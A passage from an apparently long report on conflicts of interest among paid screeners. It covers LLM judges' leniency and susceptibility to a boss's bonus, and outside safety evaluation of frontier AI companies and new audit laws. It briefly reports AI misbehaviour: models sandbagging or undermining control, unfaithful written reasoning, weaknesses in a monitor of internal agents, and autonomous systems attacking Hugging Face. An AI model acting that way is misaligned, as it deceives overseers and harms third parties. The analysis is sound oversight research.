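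Colleagues had more influence. An unsupported objection from the partner in charge of the audit changed some estimates in every setting. GPT-6 and Opus almost always moved only toward the more cautious figure, so a supervisor who keeps asking whether the estimate is strict enough could push them into unneeded work. Wang warns of this kind of over-auditing.

This is the best available evidence that a current model can resist a client, but the client made only one request, offered no argument and never mentioned the audit fee. Job offers from clients are also a standard example of a conflict of interest in auditors' ethics codes, which were probably in the models' training data. The models may be less likely to detect a conflict of interest when checking building plans.

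The result was less reassuring when the person who stood to gain was the model's boss. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models how much of a company's research or marketing spending to cut. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The researchers told every model to be objective and varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

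Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when income was just short of the target than when it was just above. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). A follow-up gives stronger evidence because it kept the boss the same and changed who received the bonus. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the boss and 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

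Three of the eight models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, showed no significant effect, and all eight are older than the models Wang tested. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and that it should ignore it cut the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking the model more generally to identify conflicts worked less reliably.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model resists an interested party better when its instructions describe that party as an outsider rather than as the boss. An applicant who buys review software could easily end up as the boss, because the vendor may tell the model to help the customer. Safer instructions would describe the applicant as the subject of the review and tell the model to ignore the fee.

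Users can sometimes correct a paid bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that recommended sponsored products, and a short request from the user removed the bias in all of them. But a tenant or an investor never talks to the screener, so can't make such a request.

### How strict models are when nobody pays

Academic peer review offers the largest comparison between AI and human screeners. Most of this research uses papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. None of the studies told the models about a fee, so they measure the models' baseline leniency.

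Many models have been very lenient. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found average scores of 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from two open-weight models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while two older models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2 from the text alone. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found a similar pattern in fully AI-written reviews. A higher pass mark can correct for scores that are uniformly too high, but it can't separate good papers from bad ones when their scores barely differ.

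Instructions can make a model much stricter without improving its judgment. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 submissions. Under standard instructions, it scored papers 1.46 points higher than human reviewers on average. Instructions written for senior reviewers, which included choosing the lower score when undecided, reduced the gap to 0.20 points. The model's ranking of the papers hardly changed, and its correlation with the human ranking rose only from 0.38 to 0.39.

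A vendor could use the same method in reverse to make a strict program lenient. A customer or regulator who checked only whether the program still ranked applications sensibly would not notice the change. Credit ratings can likewise be in the right order but too high.

Newer models are closer to human reviewers, although they differ from one another. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave 300 papers and identical instructions to three models. For the 100 papers that ICLR had rejected, the median score was 4 from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human reviewers, but 6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a conference accepted every paper that scored 6 or higher and let applicants choose among these models, applicants with rejected papers would have reason to choose Gemini, because it would pass at least half of them.

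That advantage depends on using the same pass mark for every program. Gemini also gave accepted papers a median of 8, while the other two gave 6, so a higher pass mark for Gemini would remove most of the gain from choosing it. A regulator would have to recheck the pass mark whenever a vendor changed its model or instructions.

Models can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" by models that judge whether code meets its requirements. Whether models are too lenient or too strict seems to vary with the task and the instructions, even when no payment is involved.

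### Trying again until the program says yes

The same program can give different answers to the same application, because most language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose that a bad application has a 5 percent chance of passing. If every try is independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten tries is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Real tries are rarely independent, because a program that detects a fault once will probably detect it again. The table shows four ways 5 percent of bad applications could pass on the first try.

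| Which bad applications can pass | Share that pass within ten tries |
|---|---|
| All of them, with a 5 percent chance each time | 40 percent |
| Half of them, with a 10 percent chance each time | 33 percent |
| One in ten, with a 50 percent chance each time | 10 percent |
| One in twenty, which pass every time | 5 percent |

Resubmitting an application to the same program helps most when the program's decisions on many applications vary between attempts, and not at all when its mistakes are always the same. A regulator has to submit each application several times to tell these cases apart. Switching to another vendor's program may help an applicant more than retrying, because different programs are less likely to make the same mistakes.

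Showing the program its earlier verdict makes the tries less independent without making them more accurate. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts, sometimes after showing them a randomly chosen failing score as the earlier result. Seeing the failing score lowered the share of texts accepted by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1, although two of the models showed no clear drop. The effect on scores was weakest for code review.

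A visible history would discourage people from resubmitting a bad application unchanged, but it would count against an applicant who had corrected the fault or whom the program had wrongly failed. In a test on company data, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a wrong earlier label blocked 48 percent of error corrections and turned about 10 percent of correct judgments into wrong ones. A warning to ignore the history did not reduce the overall effect on scores.

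It would be better to keep the count of tries outside the model. The model could judge each submission afresh, while the certificate showed how many times the applicant had submitted it and whether anything had changed. Economists suggest the same remedy for issuers who approach several rating agencies and publish only the best result.

### Two hundred rules and a faultless application

Small error rates cause a different problem when a program checks many rules. Suppose that it checks 200 and wrongly flags 1 percent of those that an application meets. If the errors are independent, the chance that a faultless application gets at least one needless comment is

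1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

The average faultless application gets two such comments. An error rate of 1 percent isn't unusually high, since Seattle's test of plan-checking software found needless flags in 1.9 percent of checks. For nine in ten faultless applications to get no such comments, the program could wrongly flag only about one rule in 1,900.

If the program makes fresh random errors each time, a faultless application has a 13 percent chance of a clean result and needs an average of 7.5 tries to get one. At $20 a check, the applicant would pay about $150 instead of $20. The vendor would collect the extra money even if nobody had designed the program to flag faults that aren't there.

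Correlated errors are worse for some applicants and better for the rest. If all the wrong flags fell on a tenth of applications, perhaps those with unusual designs, each of those would get 20 and the others none. Resubmitting would not help, because the same flags would come back. Those applicants would need a person who could overrule the program.

A vendor could reduce needless comments by running each check twice and reporting only the faults that appear both times. If the errors in the two runs were independent, the share of faultless applications with a needless comment would fall from 87 to 2 percent. But a real fault that a single run catches 90 percent of the time would be missed 19 percent of the time instead of 10.

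### Planted test cases and faults that repeat everywhere

Software is much easier to test than a human reviewer. A regulator can prepare applications with known faults, mix them with real ones, and count how many of the faulty ones the program passes. If the program normally passes 5 percent of bad applications, it should pass about 20 out of 400, and would rarely pass more than 30 by chance. If the vendor has made it lenient enough to pass 10 percent, it should pass about 40. At $2 a review, the test costs $800, compared with $48,000 for human reviewers at $120 a review.

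The regulator should also plant faultless applications, to count unnecessary comments. It should submit the tests through ordinary customer accounts, including those of large customers, because a vendor could use a more lenient setting for its most valuable clients. Frequent tests would almost certainly catch a vendor that relaxed its standard for everybody.

Records of each decision help too, but they need to contain more than the program's own explanation. Wang found that when models changed an estimate after a challenge, they usually justified the new figure from the case documents and mentioned the challenger only in a minority of cases. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that older models judged more leniently when told what a bad verdict would lead to, and that one model's written reasoning never mentioned those consequences. A useful log would therefore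 contain the full instructions, every message and every staff override, and someone other than the vendor should hold a copy.

A program can also apply one standard to everybody, whereas garages and human inspectors differ widely. That standard lasts only until the next update, and a model's results can vary even without one. When Wang ran identical trials twice, the share in which Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its estimate was eight percentage points higher the second time. Wang recommends testing again after every update.

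The main argument against relying on one program is that it can repeat the same mistake in every case. Suppose 100 inspectors each miss a different tenth of all building defects, while a program always misses the same tenth. Both miss the same number on average. But when one inspector misses a kind of weak joint, another may catch it on the next project, whereas a program that misses it would approve it in every building in the city.

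*LLM-REVal* (2025) gives an example of a shared bias. Its AI reviewers preferred the AI-written paper in 66 percent of pairs and the human-written one in 26 percent. A back-check by a second program built on the same model would probably show the same preference. Planted cases might not reveal it either, since they contain only the faults somebody thought to plant.

Applicants can also learn what a program overlooks, especially if they can run it themselves. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, models a journal whose experts read a random share of papers and whose software screens the rest. Authors can pay to fix the flaws that the software detects without making the paper any better. If some authors with flagged papers do this and others do not, the extra value of an approved paper settles at

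fee + k/(1 − e),

where k is the cost of the cosmetic fixes and e is the share of papers that experts read. If approval is free, the fixes cost $300 and experts read a quarter of the papers, approval is worth $400, however good the software is at finding flaws. If AI cuts the cost of the fixes to $30, approval is worth only $40. Expert review of a random sample raises the value because authors cannot get past the experts with cosmetic changes, so cheap software does not remove the need for some human checking.

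## Safety evaluations that frontier AI companies pay for

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, invite or hire outside evaluators to look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The developer is the applicant, the evaluator is the screener, and the relying parties include anyone a dangerous model could harm. Unlike a garage or a plan reviewer, the evaluator does not usually issue a certificate, and the developer can usually release the model whatever the evaluator finds. The developer gets an outside opinion that it can show to customers, governments and the public.

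### What an outside evaluator does

Before a release, the developer gives the evaluator access to an early version of the model, called a checkpoint. The evaluator gives the model tasks, studies the results and sends the developer an assessment. The developer often summarises the assessment in its system card, a document that it publishes with the model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work, including independent evaluations, in which a group applies its own methods. For GPT-5, the evaluators included METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete by itself, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of virology. Some groups tested versions without the usual safeguards, because a model can refuse a task it is able to do. Others could read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal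 that it is underperforming on purpose.

In a methodology review, outsiders criticise the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, because few outsiders have the equipment to test how dangerous retraining could make it. In the third kind of work, expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and answer a survey about how much it helped.

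The developer controls most of the terms of an outside evaluation, including whether to invite evaluators at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's framework commits the company to outside tests only if it thinks a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". The developer also decides what evaluators can see. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to a company's live internal systems. The contract sets the terms for payment and publication.

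Apollo Research, an evaluation group, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, the company's own staff may have used the model for months, and a model that works against its developer could already have done damage. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo Research argues that a final test could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

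Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators in September 2026.

### Who evaluates, and who funds them

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran about 166, or a little over two per card. The same few outside groups appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports much of the work, and this concentration is greater than chance would produce.

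These figures cover only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. The count would miss an outside test that a developer commissioned but left out of the system card. A developer could therefore hide an unfavourable result, much as a borrower can hide an unfavourable rating by never publishing it. The count also gives a short benchmark the same weight as an investigation that takes months, so it doesn't measure how much outsiders influenced each release.

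*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names only four private evaluators as examples: METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. It also mentions a small number of government agencies, including the UK AI Security Institute. Few developers take part, and they do so voluntarily.

### Anthropic pays one of its large customers

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which will involve testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

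Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

Accenture has more to lose than the evaluation work. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its model, Claude. By September, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators published something that made companies distrust Claude, Accenture could lose some of its consulting sales. V, the value of the client in the earlier inequality s·V > p·D, therefore includes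 the profit from both the consulting and the evaluation. The pollution auditors in Gujarat who hoped to sell consulting to the plants they audited had a similar interest.

The relationship also gives Accenture some protection. Anthropic would not want to lose so large a customer by dismissing Accenture over an honest report, and Accenture has many other clients. The announcements alone don't show which pressure is stronger.

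A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can meet that standard only if dependence means relying on Anthropic for a large share of its income. A stricter reading would exclude any evaluator whose work Anthropic funds.

### METR inside Anthropic

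METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and charge for use of their models.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

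METR had previously worked under tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR. Anthropic could redact anything in the review or block its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after reading Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

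The new arrangement produced its first major report on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

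METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. This is believable, since the evidence concerned how the company makes progress, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to trust METR's judgment.

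Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusion. This let Anthropic decide what the public would learn about, much as a client can leave risky code outside a smart-contract audit, though it did not make METR's other findings lenient.

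METR also disclosed that one member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and had turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Even if METR refuses a company's money, it can't easily stop the company from hiring its staff.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms these organisations describe fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's.

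Each organisation has a different task:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
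- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, including problems that the company's tests may have missed.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to its client has an unusually large V, although Goodfire's refusal suggests it values its independence.

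Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

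The public will receive less information than the committee. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its most worrying result came from one of those models, the committee would learn about it, but Transluce could not publish it.

Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

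These publication terms are better than those OpenAI described in November 2025, when it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contracts required written approval and made their own terms confidential, so a reader might not have known what an assessor had agreed to leave out. Apollo Research and Transluce can now explain the conditions they work under, which helps those who rely on their reports decide how much to trust a reassuring one.

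OpenAI also said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and that no payment depended on the result. Some assessors declined payment. This policy rules out a fee for a pass, which is F in the condition F + s·V > p·D, but not s·V, because OpenAI still decided whom to invite back.

### What critics object to

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

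METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

The staffing objection is harder to judge. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, almost seven times the median for smart-contract audits in the Trail of Bits sample. But METR was studying how a whole company does research, which is a broader subject than the single program a smart-contract audit examines. The fifteen or so interviews could have reached only a small part of the company's staff.

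Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its regulator away. This seems the strongest of the three criticisms. After Gyges wrote, Anthropic decided to drop the check on computing power, which shows how the company can limit an evaluator without ending the relationship.

OpenAI's critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might deter an employee who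 wanted to report a problem quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Anthropic defends its arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An evaluator can read the material and publish its reasoned conclusions instead.

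METR's outside funding addresses the objection that Anthropic pays for its opinions, but not the objections about friendships or revocable access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed in comments reported by EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Some closeness may be hard to avoid, because people who have experience testing frontier models are likely to know the people who build them. The economist who studied Italian town auditors saw a similar trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping useful knowledge.

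### Unwelcome findings and what followed

Evaluators have published several findings unfavorable to developers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and wording, and because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

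Anthropic did not end the relationship. METR's team began its assessment inside the company on 12 August, three months after the critical review.

The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was also critical. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related gap between what Anthropic published and what it told METR. The public report said that AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

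AP (2026) reported the finding on the day METR published it, and NPR noted that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. METR could not have found the difference between the two versions without access to the private report.

OpenAI has also received bad news from outsiders. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has since reached a preliminary agreement with METR for another test of its monitoring. After outsiders criticised its method in the gpt-oss review, OpenAI changed the method and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

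These cases show that an evaluator can criticise a developer and still be invited back, but not how often evaluators soften their reports, because only published reports are visible. A developer that expects harsh treatment can also avoid inviting the evaluator. Most of the cases come from METR, which takes no fee, so they provide little evidence of how an evaluator like Accenture will behave.

Developers can clearly influence evaluators, since the contracts give them control over access and scope. There is much less evidence that evaluators have changed their conclusions in response. Researchers have been able to check credit ratings against later losses, and Gujarat's pollution audits against repeat measurements, but none of the studies or agreements described here provides a comparable test of AI evaluators. The redactions, the job offer and the dropped check are reasons to look for bias,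 but they don't measure it.

### How this market differs from ratings and garages

The evidence on credit ratings and emissions tests comes from markets with many more transactions and clearer standards than the market for AI safety evaluations. The table compares the features that matter most for a screener's incentives.

| | Bond ratings | Emissions tests | Frontier AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
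| Applicants | Many issuers | Millions of car owners | A handful of developers |
| Screeners | Three large agencies and some smaller ones | Often several garages within driving distance | A few specialist groups, government institutes and Accenture |
| Standard | A common scale of grades | A legal limit | No agreed pass mark |
| How mistakes come to light | Defaults, often years later | Roadside or repeat tests | Incidents, or another evaluator with similar access |
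| What the screener earns | Fees | Fees and often repair work | Fees, free use of models, and access |

Frontier AI has so few developers that an evaluator depends heavily on each one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one of them had refused to work with METR again, METR would have lost a quarter of the participants, whereas a rating agency with 1,000 clients of equal size would lose 0.1 percent of its business if one left.

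The small number of evaluators, however, lowers s, the chance that an evaluator loses a client by criticizing it. A developer that dismissed METR would have trouble finding a replacement with the same experience, and journalists would ask why it had done so. This protection may weaken as more firms enter the market. At Chilean inspection stations, the first competitor caused most of the increase in leniency. More evaluators would allow more testing, but if developers still choose their own evaluators, a lenient one may win work from the rest.

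The lack of a pass mark makes leniency harder to detect. A garage that passes a car above the legal limit has broken a rule, but an AI evaluator can be lenient without breaking one, by calling a risk "low" instead of "uncertain" or by testing a narrower question. Developers set their own thresholds, such as the early warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed, but a company that writes its own threshold also helps decide what counts as crossing it.

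Severe failures are also too rare to reveal much about an evaluator's accuracy. If evaluators wrongly reassured the public about 100 models, and each model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, we would expect about one catastrophe in ten years. Until one happened, a careless evaluator's record would look the same as a careful one's. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, may expose mistakes sooner, but they involve only some of the dangers that evaluators look for.

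Even an evaluator that refuses fees has a reason to soften its reports, because it needs access to a company's models, and inside information makes its reports more valuable to readers and donors. Suppose an unpaid evaluator receives $400,000 worth of free tokens a year and values its access at another $1 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing both by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is $70,000. If a softened report has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty for softening it would have to exceed $3.5 million to outweigh that loss.

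The penalty could be that large for METR, whose donors would have little reason to support it if they stopped trusting its warnings. But refusing a company's money doesn't reduce V to zero. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Whether evaluators could ask for too much

Unneeded work seems a smaller risk here than leniency, at least under the present agreements. An extra round of review is worthwhile for the evaluator when r − c > t·V, but METR and Transluce charge OpenAI nothing, so the fee, r, is zero. OpenAI can also refuse to extend Transluce's six weeks or to grant more access.

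Accenture has more opportunity to recommend unneeded work, because it has a five-year partnership in a field without standards for how much testing is enough, and its business is advising companies on how to use AI. An evaluator in that position could recommend extra tests for its own staff to run, or find problems for its consultants to fix. A garage that both tests and repairs cars has the same temptation. But Anthropic can judge technical advice much better than most motorists can, so it should recognise unneeded work more easily. A fixed annual budget would also remove the gain from adding tests, while payment per test would increase it.

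Some of the nonprofit and specialist evaluators also have products. Transluce offers Docent, software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and may use some of its own tools in the OpenAI pilot. Apollo Research promotes its product Watcher on its website. Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI. Each could persuade itself that a developer needs the kind of tool it makes. These tools may also be the best for the job, and there is no public evidence that any of the three has recommended unnecessary work.

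Donations could instead encourage an evaluator to be too strict, because donors who worry about AI may be more willing to fund one that keeps finding reasons for concern. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low, and it listed reasons why its estimate of the speed-up might be too high. Both are some evidence against this effect.

An excessive demand could still be expensive. Fifteen interviews take up little of a large company's time, but a test that delays a major release by a month could cost far more than the evaluation itself. Counting such a test as unneeded work requires a standard for how much testing a model needs, and developers and evaluators have not agreed on one.

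## Laws and funding plans for auditors of frontier AI

In 2026 three American states passed laws about outside auditors of AI, and members of Congress introduced a more demanding bill. Most of these measures rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems or their developers. All of the measures leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

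| | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who chooses and pays | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if they are large | The developer | No designated body |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Usually the company, from up to five approved IVOs | The state consumer-protection department, which approves IVOs |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | The Government Operations Agency, which can end an IVO's designation |
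| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, if they are large, with extra assessments for the very largest | The developer | The Commerce Department, which would license the IVOs that do the extra assessments |

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

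The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. A developer that dislikes the result can still hire another auditor the next year. The act also bars the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other. It does not define the term, which presumably covers shares but may not cover a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

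The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act, which mainly means publishing a safety framework and keeping to it. The developer writes that framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so a company with loose thresholds could get a favourable report even from an honest and careful auditor.

Auditors can read unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the state. Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply to the developer, for example if it skips the audit. The act does not license auditors, provide for back-checks of their work or set a specific penalty for wrongly reporting compliance. Only their reputation, their profession or other laws would give auditors reason to fear being caught.

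### Optional assessments in Connecticut and California

Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years and that companies can earn seals of approval. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies can also use a successful assessment as supporting evidence in civil cases. These benefits give companies a reason to volunteer and to prefer the IVO most likely to approve them. Limiting the pilot to five IVOs only slightly reduces companies' ability to shop for a lenient one, since Chilean inspection stations became more lenient with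 even a single competitor.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the same date, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms the signature. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished, reports instead that the bill failed.

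The essay describes an early version of SB 813, which legislators later rewrote. Under that version, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops that presumption and instead makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm from AI.

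By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. An IVO may accept payment from the developer at reasonable market rates, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether an IVO is controlled by the developer or depends on it for operations or management. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

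California can therefore punish a bad auditor, which Illinois has no special power to do. But developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the law does not require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests. IVOs have to send the state only a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, contains two kinds of review. In one, each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check that it was following its own safety framework. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The wording, including the ban on financial interests, is close to the Illinois law's, but federal officials would set minimum requirements for the framework.

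The second review would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. According to Kalkar and colleagues, licensed IVOs would assess every six months whether these developers' precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe. The Commerce Department would license only IVOs that had shown their independence from the AI industry. Officials would have to decide whether a group like METR, which refuses companies' money but accepts free use of their models, meets that test.

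The bill also has an unusually direct penalty for leniency. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of any IVO whose verified models turned out to lack adequate precautions. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

This exception could encourage unneeded work. Suppose a licence is worth $20 million to an IVO, and adding one more recommendation to a report costs the IVO $2,000 and lowers its chance of losing the licence by one in 2,000. Adding the recommendation is then worth $10,000 to the IVO, even if following it would cost the developer $1 million and make nobody safer. Commerce would need to review excessive demands as well as wrong passes.

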